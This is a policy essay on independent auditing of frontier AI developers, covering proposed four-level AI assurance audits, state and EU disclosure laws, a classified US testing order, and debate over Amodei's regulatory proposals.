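Coordinated disclosure also needs legal protection for the people who look for flaws. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers who test AI models without permission may fear being sued or losing their accounts. They recommend safe harbours against both for researchers who act in good faith, follow responsible disclosure practices and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise most of this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

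### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published an audit proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They argue that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expert interpretation, and because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. They therefore want independent auditors to see the confidential evidence and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. Because auditors' access can range from limited to nearly complete, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

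| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; several model versions through an online interface, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
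| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Hidden training runs, problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data, staff and internal safety messages | Continuous monitoring found no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
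| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous skills, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given some investment. They were unsure about the two higher levels, but guessed they would be ready in early and late 2027 if major investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

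The assurance level is well suited to a public record because it is very useful to readers and almost no use to attackers. A bare verdict of "met" doesn't show whether it followed three weeks of testing or three years of monitoring. The AAL-1 example is also carefully worded. It reports that the auditors found no evidence of a skill in three weeks, which is weaker than finding that the skill is absent.

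A full audit report would state:

- the scope, with anything excluded and why, including any refusal of access
- the assurance level
- the conclusions, with the auditor's reservations
- the reasoning, with enough evidence for another auditor to repeat the key steps
- recommendations for fixing problems

The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes regulators would see all of this. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions. The company could also publish its own summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes about redaction.

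The standard public summary would therefore include the verdict and two useful additions but omit the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues could add coded reasons at little risk, since the decision rule, the validity problems and the general type of failure are rarely dangerous to publish. Without these reasons, a reader who doubted the auditor would have nothing to check.

Several of the proposal's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that carry out evaluations or could sell audits, so they have an interest in a larger market. Their main argument still holds, because an auditor with the logs could catch a false token budget. Auditors can also be wrong or compromised, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were, so the proposal includes an oversight body that would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If a company refused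 access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it.

### What the law requires

Current rules divide information between the public and the authorities in very different ways.

| Rule | What the public sees | What authorities receive | Outside check | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A CE mark and, for many systems, an entry in a public database | Technical documentation on request | Only for some systems | Originally August 2026 for most systems |
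| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | A summary of the model report, if necessary | The full safety framework and model report | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Legal duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | January 2026 |
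| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework | Registration and incident reports | No audit required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Annual independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No publication required | Early access to models, voluntarily | The government makes the assessment | Signed in June 2026 |

The EU's CE mark shows only a pass. A company puts it on a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to declare that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most of these systems, the company does the assessment itself. The European Commission has sought to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

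The Act's mark for high-risk systems gives the public a verdict without reasons. The most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats separately as models with "systemic risk", get no mark. Their developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report has to describe the developer's safety margins, which are similar to a guard band, and the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which are similar to validity conditions. The public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer can remove sensitive parts.

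California's SB 53 relies more on publication. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while empowering government to check their claims. The main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish their safety framework and, with each new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. But they set their own thresholds, and the law prescribes no format that software could check.

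SB 53 also has a sensible rule on redaction. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years. Publishing a fingerprint of the full version would strengthen this rule, because an investigator could then confirm that the version in the company's files was the one it redacted.

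Frontier developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public does not see these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company had a particular incident, and a summary vague enough to prevent that may not be very informative.

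New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The value of those audits will depend on how much access the auditors get. An audit with access similar to AAL-1 would add some assurance to what developers already publish, but it would miss deliberate deception by the developer.

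### A classified test

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, describes the most secretive arrangement. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that threshold. Agencies can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

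Participation is voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose partners for early access. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software, but it doesn't mention jailbreaks of AI models.

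The agencies also kept the voluntary framework itself from the public. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found it still unpublished on 13 October. It was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, but by early November it had refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

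There is a good case for classifying the test tasks and the detailed results. Even the exact threshold might let a foreign government work out which attacks American systems can't withstand. The case for keeping the general procedure or the types of model covered secret is much weaker, because knowing them would hardly help an attacker.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies. The Federation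 also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would reveal nothing about any model.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for federal legislation in November: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

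Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. These evaluators could see failures that never reach a model report, including failures of models used only inside the company. Their access would probably exceed AAL-1, but the public would benefit only if they could publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

Anthropic's June proposals on publication included safety frameworks, system cards, a risk report at least every six months and penalties for false statements, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

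Reactions to the November plan were mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the established companies they are supposed to restrain.

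If the law covers only large companies, the cost of audits does little to support that objection. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, an AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1 per cent of revenue, and even a higher-level audit at several million dollars a year would cost around 1 per cent. Sacks's objection is stronger if the leading companies write the standards, since they could choose tests that suit their own models or procedures they already follow.

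Secret rules can also favor incumbents. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that the large companies had read the White House framework, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A newcomer can't prepare for a requirement it hasn't seen. Publishing the requirement and the decision rule would reduce the incumbents' advantage, whether a government agency or an industry body ran the tests. The dangerous tasks could stay confidential.
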